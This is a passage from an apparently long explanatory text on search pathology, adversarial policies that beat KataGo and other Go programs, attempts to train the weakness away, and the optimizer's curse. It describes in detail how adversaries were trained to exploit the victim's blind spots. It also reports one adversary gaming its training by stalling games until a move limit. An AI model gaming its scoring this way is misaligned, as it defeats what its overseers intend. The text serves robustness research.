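Most of the error came from a shift in one direction. White wants the shortest mate, so at the bottom of the tree the search takes the lowest of several noisy estimates, which is more often too low than too high. This made checkmate look closer than it was. The shift appeared almost entirely in the first round of minimax and affected all positions about equally, so it hardly changed which move looked best. Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the shift, the remaining error fell steeply with depth for every evaluator whose initial error was below three moves.

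They also had each evaluator play White from all 25,233 winning positions that were not already checkmate, with Black defending perfectly. Deeper search brought White closer to the shortest possible win until the results levelled off, at a depth that depended on the evaluator. Evaluators with errors well above three moves could not force mate within the 50 moves allowed, however deep the search went. The programs were allowed to recognise stalemate and the loss of the rook but not checkmate, which may be why even 32 plies did not produce perfect play.

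The authors concluded that this shift had hidden the benefit of minimax in the earlier models. That is a good answer to Beal, who had compared the scores themselves, but it does not answer Nau, who measured how often the program chose the right move. A shift that affects every move equally cannot make a program choose worse moves, but in Pearl's game the choices did get worse.

### Pathology inside ordinary games

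Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. They concluded that pathology, which had long seemed limited to invented games, was more common than people had thought. This is compatible with the Belle results, because deeper search can choose worse moves in many positions and still win more games overall. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that deeper search had almost always produced stronger players in all popular games, although no theoretical model had supported the belief that it should.

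Luštrek found a weak but common form of pathology when a program plans routes on maps from commercial computer games. Its causes have little to do with minimax. The algorithm updates its estimates as it travels, and this worked best with short searches. It also searches again only after moving as many steps as it looked ahead, so a program with a shorter search replans more often.

Monte Carlo tree search can suffer from pathology too. Researchers have built a family of abstract two-player games, modelled on features of chess, in which a standard version of the algorithm makes worse decisions with more search under a wide range of conditions. More visits may therefore not help, even when a search averages scores instead of taking the best one.

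### Which errors depth removes

Extra plies remove an error when they replace the evaluator's estimate with what actually happens. For example, one more ply corrects the score of a half-finished queen exchange. Lines that end in checkmate or a draw have scores with no error.

Deeper search also shrinks independent errors on a graded scale. Luštrek's explanation is that when the best move's score is too low, another move's score may be higher and offset part of the error. For two equally good moves with normally distributed errors, the higher score has a standard deviation about 17% smaller than that of either score. The higher score is also too high on average, but this does no harm if all the moves being compared are overrated by the same amount.

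Deeper search helps less when neighbouring positions share errors. Similarity between neighbours helped in the two-move tree because two winning moves gave the evaluator two separate chances to identify the win. If it misjudges both for the same reason, the second chance doesn't help, and the new a is b instead of b². So the similarity that makes deeper search work in chess also means that a blind spot, where one exists, is likely to cover a whole region of the tree.

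Minimax passes such an error up the tree unchanged, as averaging does. Suppose the evaluator overrates by two pawns every position the search can reach after one move, and correctly scores the positions after all other moves. The program will then prefer that move to any other that is less than two pawns better, whether it searches five plies deep or fifteen.

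## How did a weak player beat superhuman Go programs?

An opponent has to find the positions that a program overrates before it can exploit them. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained found them by playing about a million games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses. By the end, the adversary beat KataGo's strongest network almost every time, although most amateur players can beat the adversary.

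### Playing against one opponent

A Go program normally trains to do well against any opponent, whereas a best response is the strategy that does best against one particular opponent. If that opponent never changes, the game becomes a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can tackle. The opponent's exploitability is how much worse it does against a best response than a perfect player would. Researchers have calculated this exactly for a form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go is far too large for that calculation. An attacker that falls short of a best response still gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well.

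In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained an attacker of this kind. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, but chooses the opponent's moves in the search with the opponent's own policy. They first tested it on opponents whose weaknesses they could calculate, such as poker programs that always call, and the attacker usually came close to the best possible result.

They then trained it against a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. The replica's strength is uncertain because it never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it from three reference points, with results ranging from about 300th in the world to slightly better than the best human. The replica was also proprietary, so outsiders could not test it.

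### How the adversary trained

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be hard to exploit. During a game, the adversary places stones or passes, like any other player. It can also run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, as anyone who can run a copy of the program can, but it cannot see the network's weights.

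The adversary trains much as KataGo does, except that it plays against the victim instead of itself. It learns only from positions where it is its own turn to move, because the goal is to beat the victim, not imitate it.

The adversary's tree search also differs from KataGo's. On its own turns it picks moves with the usual formula, but on the victim's turns it samples a move from the probabilities given by the victim's policy network. Suppose the victim can escape a trap with only one reply, which its policy network plays 5% of the time. Minimax would score the trap as a loss because that reply exists. The adversary's search gives the trap about a 95% chance of winning, so it picks the trap over a sound move with a 20% chance.

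This method treats the victim as if it played without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. It models the victim much better but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, one move could take nearly 2.5 million network evaluations, so they used the version without the victim's search for most of the work.

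The adversary's network started from random weights, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. A random player loses nearly every game against KataGo, so it can learn little from the results alone. It can still learn from lost games because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point.

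Wang and colleagues also trained the adversary against easier opponents first. KataGo's developers publish its old networks, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a later one once it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, it played eleven networks in turn, all without search. It then played the strongest of them with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits up to 131,072.

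A high win rate could mean that the adversary had found a weakness in KataGo or that it had become the better Go player, so Wang and colleagues tracked how much computation it used and tested it against weak players. The adversary's network was small, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's needed. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more did not help, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

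### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first attack took 20.4 days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In that setting, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

In these games, the adversary secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes, and the game ends. The adversary gets the points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for the large areas that still contain the adversary's stones.

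In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted the adversary's win rate almost exactly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they are so unlike anything in its self-play games.

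A little search is enough to stop this attack, because it only has to look two passes ahead to reach the actual result. At 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only about 15% of games to the standard adversary. The version that models the victim's search still won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16 visits. The first version of the paper, in late 2022, had reported wins in over 80% of games against KataGo at 64 visits. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with settings closer to match play, the adversary could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

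### Does the attack depend on computer scoring?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, commenters pointed out that KataGo would have won easily under the scoring human players use. On this view, the adversary had exploited a quirk of the Tromp-Taylor rules. One commenter thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing as its human users would want.

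One of the researchers behind the paper replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules as the adversary and that its network takes the current rules as an input. KataGo's version of the rules automatically removes dead stones only where the opponent could not save them even with unlimited moves in a row, and the areas in these games did not meet that condition. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier to suit human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off.

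Another commenter accepted most of this but doubted that it showed a problem with KataGo's training, because such positions may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn about them. The commenter also argued that a program that searches does not need a network that is always right, and that teaching the network to avoid this trick might make it weaker elsewhere.

The reply answers the objection that KataGo was playing a different game, since KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. But a few search visits correct the mistake, and no human referee would punish it, so it is weak evidence of how KataGo performs in normal use.

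Wang and colleagues then prevented this mistake by forbidding the victim to pass until its only legal moves were inside territory that the opponent could never take. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule hardly affected KataGo's general strength. Against the original program, the modified one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

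The modification did create one new weakness. In a seki, whichever player moves first loses their stones, so the right move is often to pass. A program that may not pass eventually has to make the losing move. Another adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions. It beat the modified program consistently but lost to the original.

### The cyclic attack

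Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the modified KataGo. This adversary wins by capturing a large cyclic group, a chain of KataGo's stones that closes into a ring. Human players would also count these games as wins. A later commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought this answered the complaint about technicalities.

| Adversary | KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
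|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | Original | No search | 1,047 of 1,048 |
| Passing | No early passing | No search | 0 of 1,000 |
| Cyclic | No early passing | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Cyclic | No early passing | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Cyclic | Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

The adversary wins just as often without the passing rule (last row), so it does not depend on that rule. It still wins most games when KataGo uses ten million visits per move.

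This attack took much more computation than the first. It used 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation, although an earlier version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went to the victim's searches. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, while KataGo had trained on about 57 million.

KataGo at 4,096 visits is estimated to be far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and linked it to KataGo through matches between programs. They estimated that KataGo is stronger than the best humans from about 128 visits, and more than 600 rating points above them at 512. The method assumes that a program that does well against one opponent will do well against others, and this assumption fails for the adversary.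 Even so, the margin is large enough that a fairly large error would not change the conclusion.

The adversary developed the cyclic attack gradually. An expert player on the team studied samples of its games from different stages of training. Early on, it won through various captures with no clear plan. After about 220 million training steps, it lured KataGo into building large groups with few liberties and surrounded them with stones that KataGo could capture but often didn't. This beat KataGo without search, but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on cyclic groups. It began to beat KataGo consistently even with strong search only near 500 million steps, using traps that took more moves to close.

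As the adversary improved against the strongest network, it got worse against one of the earliest and weakest. Like a human beginner, the weak network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some of them happen to save the group, even though the network does not seem to detect the trap.

### How a cyclic game unfolds

The expert also analysed one typical win move by move. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

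1. **Opening.** The adversary plays poor moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
2. **Bait.** At move 20, the adversary starts a sequence that leaves a small square group of its stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary plays close to the edges, and KataGo takes control of the centre.
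3. **Ring.** KataGo's stones surround the small group and join up on the far side, forming a ring with White's stones inside it.
4. **Encirclement.** From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo often plays elsewhere because it is already strong in that area.
5. **Capture.** Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move and still win by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring cannot escape.

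The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no way to recover such a large loss.

The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had created a cyclic group or a group one stone short of being cyclic. In four, it could have captured the group but played elsewhere, and KataGo then rescued the group. The adversary made some of these mistakes because it modelled KataGo as if KataGo did not search, and so predicted that KataGo would leave the group undefended. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the group to another one. KataGo may not have made those moves in response to the danger, since a player with a large lead might make them anyway.

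The attack also needs space. The adversary built the ring and won only on boards that were at least 12 by 12.

### A circle of wins

The adversary is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, and stronger players hold dan ranks. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of his games.

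The tests against humans put the adversary at a slight disadvantage, because its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much. An attack trained against one KataGo network often works poorly against another, so there is little reason to expect it to work on people.

The results therefore form a circle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and professionals beat novices, who beat the adversary. Ratings cannot represent this because they give each player a single number. A player who wins 97.3% of games is rated about 620 Elo points above the opponent. Based on these games alone, the adversary would be rated at least 1,200 points above the best human.

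The adversary beats the Go program but loses to the novice, which is also the best evidence that it exploits a specific flaw. If it had found a more efficient way to become a stronger Go player, it would have beaten the novice too.

Many researchers did not expect this from a program as strong as KataGo. Circles are common among weak players and can slow down self-play early in training, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that they become rarer in games like Go as skill increases. That may still hold among players who try to play well in general, but not once an opponent trains only to beat one of them.

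### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other programs that they consider superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. The samples are too small to show whether one program is more vulnerable than the other. Both win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. The adversary was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

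Unlike the adversary, a person can adapt to a new opponent. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without computer help. He first places a small group of stones for the program to surround. He then surrounds the program's ring of stones from the outside, without making the threat obvious too early, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

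His main opponent was JBXKata005, a version of KataGo with no connection to the research team and then the strongest program available to play on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he still captured the cyclic group, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

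Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start and won games in which it began with three, five and nine extra stones on the board. Weaker Go players can receive this kind of handicap, and nine stones is the usual maximum. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or computer. Pelrine reported too few of these games to give a reliable win rate, but no ordinary difference in skill could explain his wins.

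Other players later used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. This suggests that they share a weakness and that a player can exploit it without training a new adversary for each program. The attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves, so Shannon's remedy of choosing at random between good moves would do little against it.

### Ordinary play in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first game and won the next two. The Korea Times reported that it was the first time a human had won an official match against KataGo under this handicap.

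With the two-stone advantage, Shin started the deciding game with a computer-estimated 99% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of 18.5 points. He concentrated on territory and avoided complicated fights. His estimated chance never fell below 95%, and he won by 11.5 points. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and many experts said beforehand that even one win would be a success. Afterwards, he said he still was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

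Pelrine beat a version of KataGo after giving it nine extra stones, while the world's best player needed two extra stones himself to win a close match. The program versions and conditions differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows that a program's strength in ordinary play is a poor predictor of its strength against someone who knows its weakness.

Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, made a similar point in a livestream. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an August article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, he said people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. He called this exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength. He said researchers first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do it too.

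This fits the history of the cyclic attack, although Ke described the method only as playing chaotic moves until the program wears itself out. Pelrine played more deliberately than that. Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time. Nobody can check this, but AlphaGo relied on the same combination of neural networks and tree search as the programs that have since lost to cyclic attacks.

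### Similar attacks in other games

Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020 and tested it on simulated robots that competed physically. The robots were well below human level, and small changes in their movements were often enough to make them lose. The Go attack extended the method to a much stronger victim that can also search before it moves.

Lan and colleagues tried a different attack on KataGo in 2022. They added two moves that hardly changed who was winning to a position, and found that KataGo could then play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the altered game record makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have much easier ways to win.

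Poker researchers were looking for worst-case opponents well before the Go attacks, because strong poker programs are meant to be hard to exploit. One method, local best response, looks a few steps ahead and judges positions with a simple rule. Timbers and colleagues cite a test in which one fixed program appeared to lose between about 0.5 and 3.8 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), depending on which bets the attacker considered. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. The wide range also shows that a poorly designed attack can badly underestimate a weakness.

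Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for difficult situations in video-game football instead of training an opponent. His method divides the pitch into 160 areas, repeatedly changes the positions of the ball and players, and keeps the situations where TiZero, a strong trained football program, does much worse than another program would. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. The method can find weaknesses in situations that no opponent could bring about, so finding one does not by itself show that an opponent could win by using it.

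Wang and colleagues attacked only Go programs, which they acknowledged may be unusually vulnerable. They suggested testing the same method on strong programs for other games.

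## Can the weakness be trained away?

David Wu, who develops KataGo, began training it against the cyclic attack in December 2022. Within months KataGo was winning nearly all its games against the original cyclic adversary. That adversary is a fixed attack, which is not updated in response to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker retrains the adversary against the defended program. Researchers have done this several times and found new ways to win each time.

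### Practice on cyclic positions

Cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo's network had little chance to learn about them. Wu started 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-written positions modelled on the adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there, and if it misjudges a cyclic group and loses it, training on the result lowers the value network's scores for such positions. As Go players online found other cyclic positions, Wu added those too, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

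The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's web page, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against it. The undefended network had lost every game without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against the May 2023 network. It still won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a strongly superhuman setting. Its win rate had been 97% before KataGo's five months of practice.

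Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, attacked KataGo again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year. The team kept training the retrained adversary against successive KataGo networks as Wu released them. The adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

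This adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary varied the shape more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo had learned to handle many cyclic positions, so the adversary had to specialise in the ones that still worked.

### The gift attack

An adversary that already knows a cyclic attack will probably find another cyclic attack. To look for other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues started a new adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. After training against the December 2023 network, the new adversary won 91% of games when the network played at 512 visits. The team estimates that this network is superhuman from about 64 visits.

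The attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids it because the capture would recreate an earlier position. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

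It is unclear why KataGo offers the stones, because it trained under superko rules and its network has an input marking the moves they forbid. Even without those rules, the gift would gain nothing, and a human player would connect the stones instead. Extra search helps KataGo more against this attack than against the cyclic ones, perhaps because the punishment comes within a few moves.

Wu examined older networks and found that they misjudge these positions too. His practice on cyclic positions therefore probably did not create the weakness.

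During training, the gift adversary also found a flaw in how its own games were scored. The team stopped games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached this limit, and at one point 59% of games did. The researchers worried that it was winning games this way that it would have lost if play had continued, a problem that resembles the horizon effect.

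Counting stalled games as losses only reduced their share to 22%. The training penalised a heavy defeat more than a narrow one, so stalling could still be better than losing badly. The adversary stopped stalling only when the team penalised it more than the heaviest possible defeat.

### Another patch and another attack

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo also learned to resist the new cyclic adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original.

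Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that had won 47% of games in 2023 further, this time against the May 2024 network. The new version builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when the team stopped, because training against a victim with so much search required too much compute.

The table gives the extra training that each attack needed, beyond the training of the adversary it started from.

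| KataGo network | Adversary | Extra training (V100 days) | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 1,098 | 65,536 | 27% |
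| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 293 | 65,536 | 56% |

The last attack used less than 1% as much computation as all of KataGo's training, or 9% if you include the earlier adversaries it built on.

The newest adversary also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained for that network, so these results don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary had settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. A low win rate can therefore mean that the attacker trained badly, and the true weakness may be larger than any of these figures indicate.

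### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's main aim is a strong Go program, so he gives little of its training to defence. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method called iterated adversarial training, in which victim and adversary take turns improving. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and ran nine rounds.

In the first half of each round, the victim trains while the adversary stays fixed. The victim plays 18% of its games against the latest adversary and 82% against itself, to keep its general strength. In games against the adversary, it learns only from its own moves, so about 90% of the training data comes from self-play. This half ends when the victim's win rate stops improving.

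The two programs then swap roles. The victim stays fixed while the adversary trains against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its computing budget. Playing against an adversary takes more games than starting games from well-chosen positions, but nobody has to write the positions by hand.

Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play very weak Go. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 V100 days of training, and the victim still lost some games after another 47.

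The victims also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. KataGo's method trains the network on a sample of recent games, and here the sample included games from every previous round. The victim therefore kept practising against the old attacks while it learned to stop the new one. The team had not planned this, but it probably explains why the final victim, with a moderate amount of search, lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries.

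The ninth adversary, trained against the final victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including the earlier rounds, used 26% as much computation as the victim's.

In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did poorly whenever the victim used 16 visits or more, so the defence might have seemed to work if the experiment had ended after one of those rounds. But the ninth adversary beat the victims from those rounds too, even when they searched heavily, and the team concluded that the earlier adversaries had simply got stuck in training.

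All nine adversaries attacked cyclic groups, but they varied the size and position of the ring, the surrounding stones and especially the small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can save the ring by capturing the small group first. But victims that learned to handle one version still could not handle the next.

### New attackers against the final victim

An outsider trying to beat the final victim would not have the eight earlier victims to practise on. To simulate this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from the same early starting point as the gift adversary. At that point it had not learned to attack rings, but it still discovered a cyclic attack. The team named it the atari adversary because it leaves many stones in atari, where the opponent can capture them on the next move.

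The atari adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won 13% even when it did no search of its own. Another new adversary, trained starting from the original cyclic one, won 91% at 512 visits.

Neither adversary did well against a victim that searched much more. The atari adversary won only 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving. But the original adversary had gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at high search too.

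This is the best evidence that the nine rounds made a successful attack harder to find. The victim was still not safe at 4,096 visits, where the ninth adversary won most games.

The defence also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 network that the victim started from won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues had accepted in advance that it might lose some general strength.

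### Does the attacker or the defender have the advantage?

The evidence seems mixed on whether attacking or defending takes more computation. The attacks on the final victim took between 5% and 26% as much computation as the victim's own training. But over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to resist them.

The percentages compare the training of an attack with all of the victim's training, including learning to play Go, while the factor of 18 compares it only with the extra training needed to stop attacks the defender already has. That extra training takes little compute, but the defender first has to find the attack or wait for someone else to use it.

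Tseng and colleagues think attackers have the advantage. They also suggest that, because known attacks are so easy to stop, training against a large enough collection might eventually protect a Go program completely. The collection could be fairly small if practice on one kind of ring also protects the program against many others, but there was little sign of such broad protection in the nine rounds.

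The defended programs fall short of even a human amateur, who can defend against these attacks virtually every time. Pelrine could still carry out several of the attacks by hand.

Another test is how much extra search helps. As a baseline, the team measured how quickly a program pulls ahead of a copy of itself when it gets more visits than the copy. Extra search helped less than this baseline against the strongest adversaries. It helped more against the gift and atari adversaries, so a program with plenty of computing time can largely correct the errors those two exploit.

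### KataGo since May 2024

The Go website Go Magic published an edited podcast interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, in March 2026, though the conversation may be older. Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because he has added so many examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved.

Wu doubts that training examples can ever cover every case. Even without rings, the outcome of a capturing race depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, how large the enclosed spaces are and whether more than two groups are involved. A ring adds more possibilities to each of these. Training can make KataGo judge most combinations correctly, but it will still misjudge some combination with a large enough ring. He said people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

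Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against a KataGo network newer than May 2024. By then, Wu had already begun releasing stronger networks with a larger design, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because doing so would have required more work on their software. Ke Jie's remark about "playing dumb" suggests that the weakness persists in some programs, but he was not reporting a controlled test.

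KataGo has also changed its network design to a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. *Transformers are here*, an undated notice from AI Sensei, a company that offers KataGo analysis, says the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights but does not mention cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program of their own with a transformer network, and a cyclic attack beat it too, so the new design alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness.

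*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that one version of ResTNet, a network that mixes transformer layers with the kind KataGo used before, resists the cyclic adversary better than a conventional network does. This is encouraging, but KataGo also learned to resist that adversary through its ordinary training, and retrained versions of the adversary then beat KataGo.

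### Other training methods

Tseng and colleagues suggest several other approaches, which they did not test. Most of the computation goes into finding attacks, so a method that found them with less computation would let a program train against many more. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the signals inside the network instead of searching for a real input that makes it fail. It is an open question whether those disturbances would resemble the mistakes a real ring causes.

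A program could also train against a more varied set of opponents. In ordinary self-play it meets only itself, and in the nine rounds it met one line of adversaries that all used rings. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that keeps a population of players and repeatedly adds a new one that learns to beat a mixture of the others. Such a population might discover the cyclic attack without human help and learn to stop it. It might also discover other attacks, such as the gift, which the nine rounds never produced.

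DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego, aims instead for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a game like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent could exploit a program that played its equilibrium strategy perfectly. Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go's tree does not by itself rule out the method.

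That promise applies to perfect play, however. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play also provably reach an equilibrium. KataGo was clearly still far from one when the cyclic adversary beat it. Researchers would have to test a Go program trained like DeepNash against newly trained adversaries to learn whether it did better than KataGo.

Another possible defence is for the program to keep learning while it plays. The attacks so far rely on a victim that never changes. A victim that updated after its losses might correct the weakness before the adversary learned to exploit it reliably. This would work best for a program that people can only play online. Anyone can download KataGo's networks, so an attacker could practise on a private copy and use the finished attack only in important games.

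## Why does stronger optimisation magnify errors in the score?

The attacks on KataGo succeed because it plays the move its search ranks highest, even when the score behind that move is wrong. Scoring errors also affect choices that involve no game tree or opponent. If someone estimates the value of several options, each with some error, and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate. The gap usually grows with the number of options.

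A growing gap between the score and the true value doesn't necessarily mean a worse choice. Depending on the kind of error, the choice can keep improving however many options are added, or it can improve for a while and then get worse, sometimes disastrously.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average zero, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to come first if its error is positive.

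Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for an option's true value and s for its score. Let c be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then

s(c) − v(c) ≥ s(c) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher score than c. The right-hand side is the error in b's score, which averages zero because the scores are unbiased and the errors play no part in determining which option is b. The left-hand side is the amount by which c's score exceeds its true value, so this amount must average at least zero, and more than zero if there is any chance that c is worse than b.

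Ben-Haim reproduces examples from the original paper in which all the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, the highest of four by 1.03 and the highest of ten by 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ more. With three options whose true values are 1 apart, it averages 0.54, and the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time. With true values 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The overestimates for unequal options come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error made those in the original paper too small.

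Errors that options share also do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high on average. If the errors always match, that chance falls to 50% and the average overestimate disappears.

### Best of ten and best of a thousand

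Best-of-n selection generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of any score is true value and half is error, so a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2.

The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of ten scores averages 2.18. Half of this, 1.09, is true value. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

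| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
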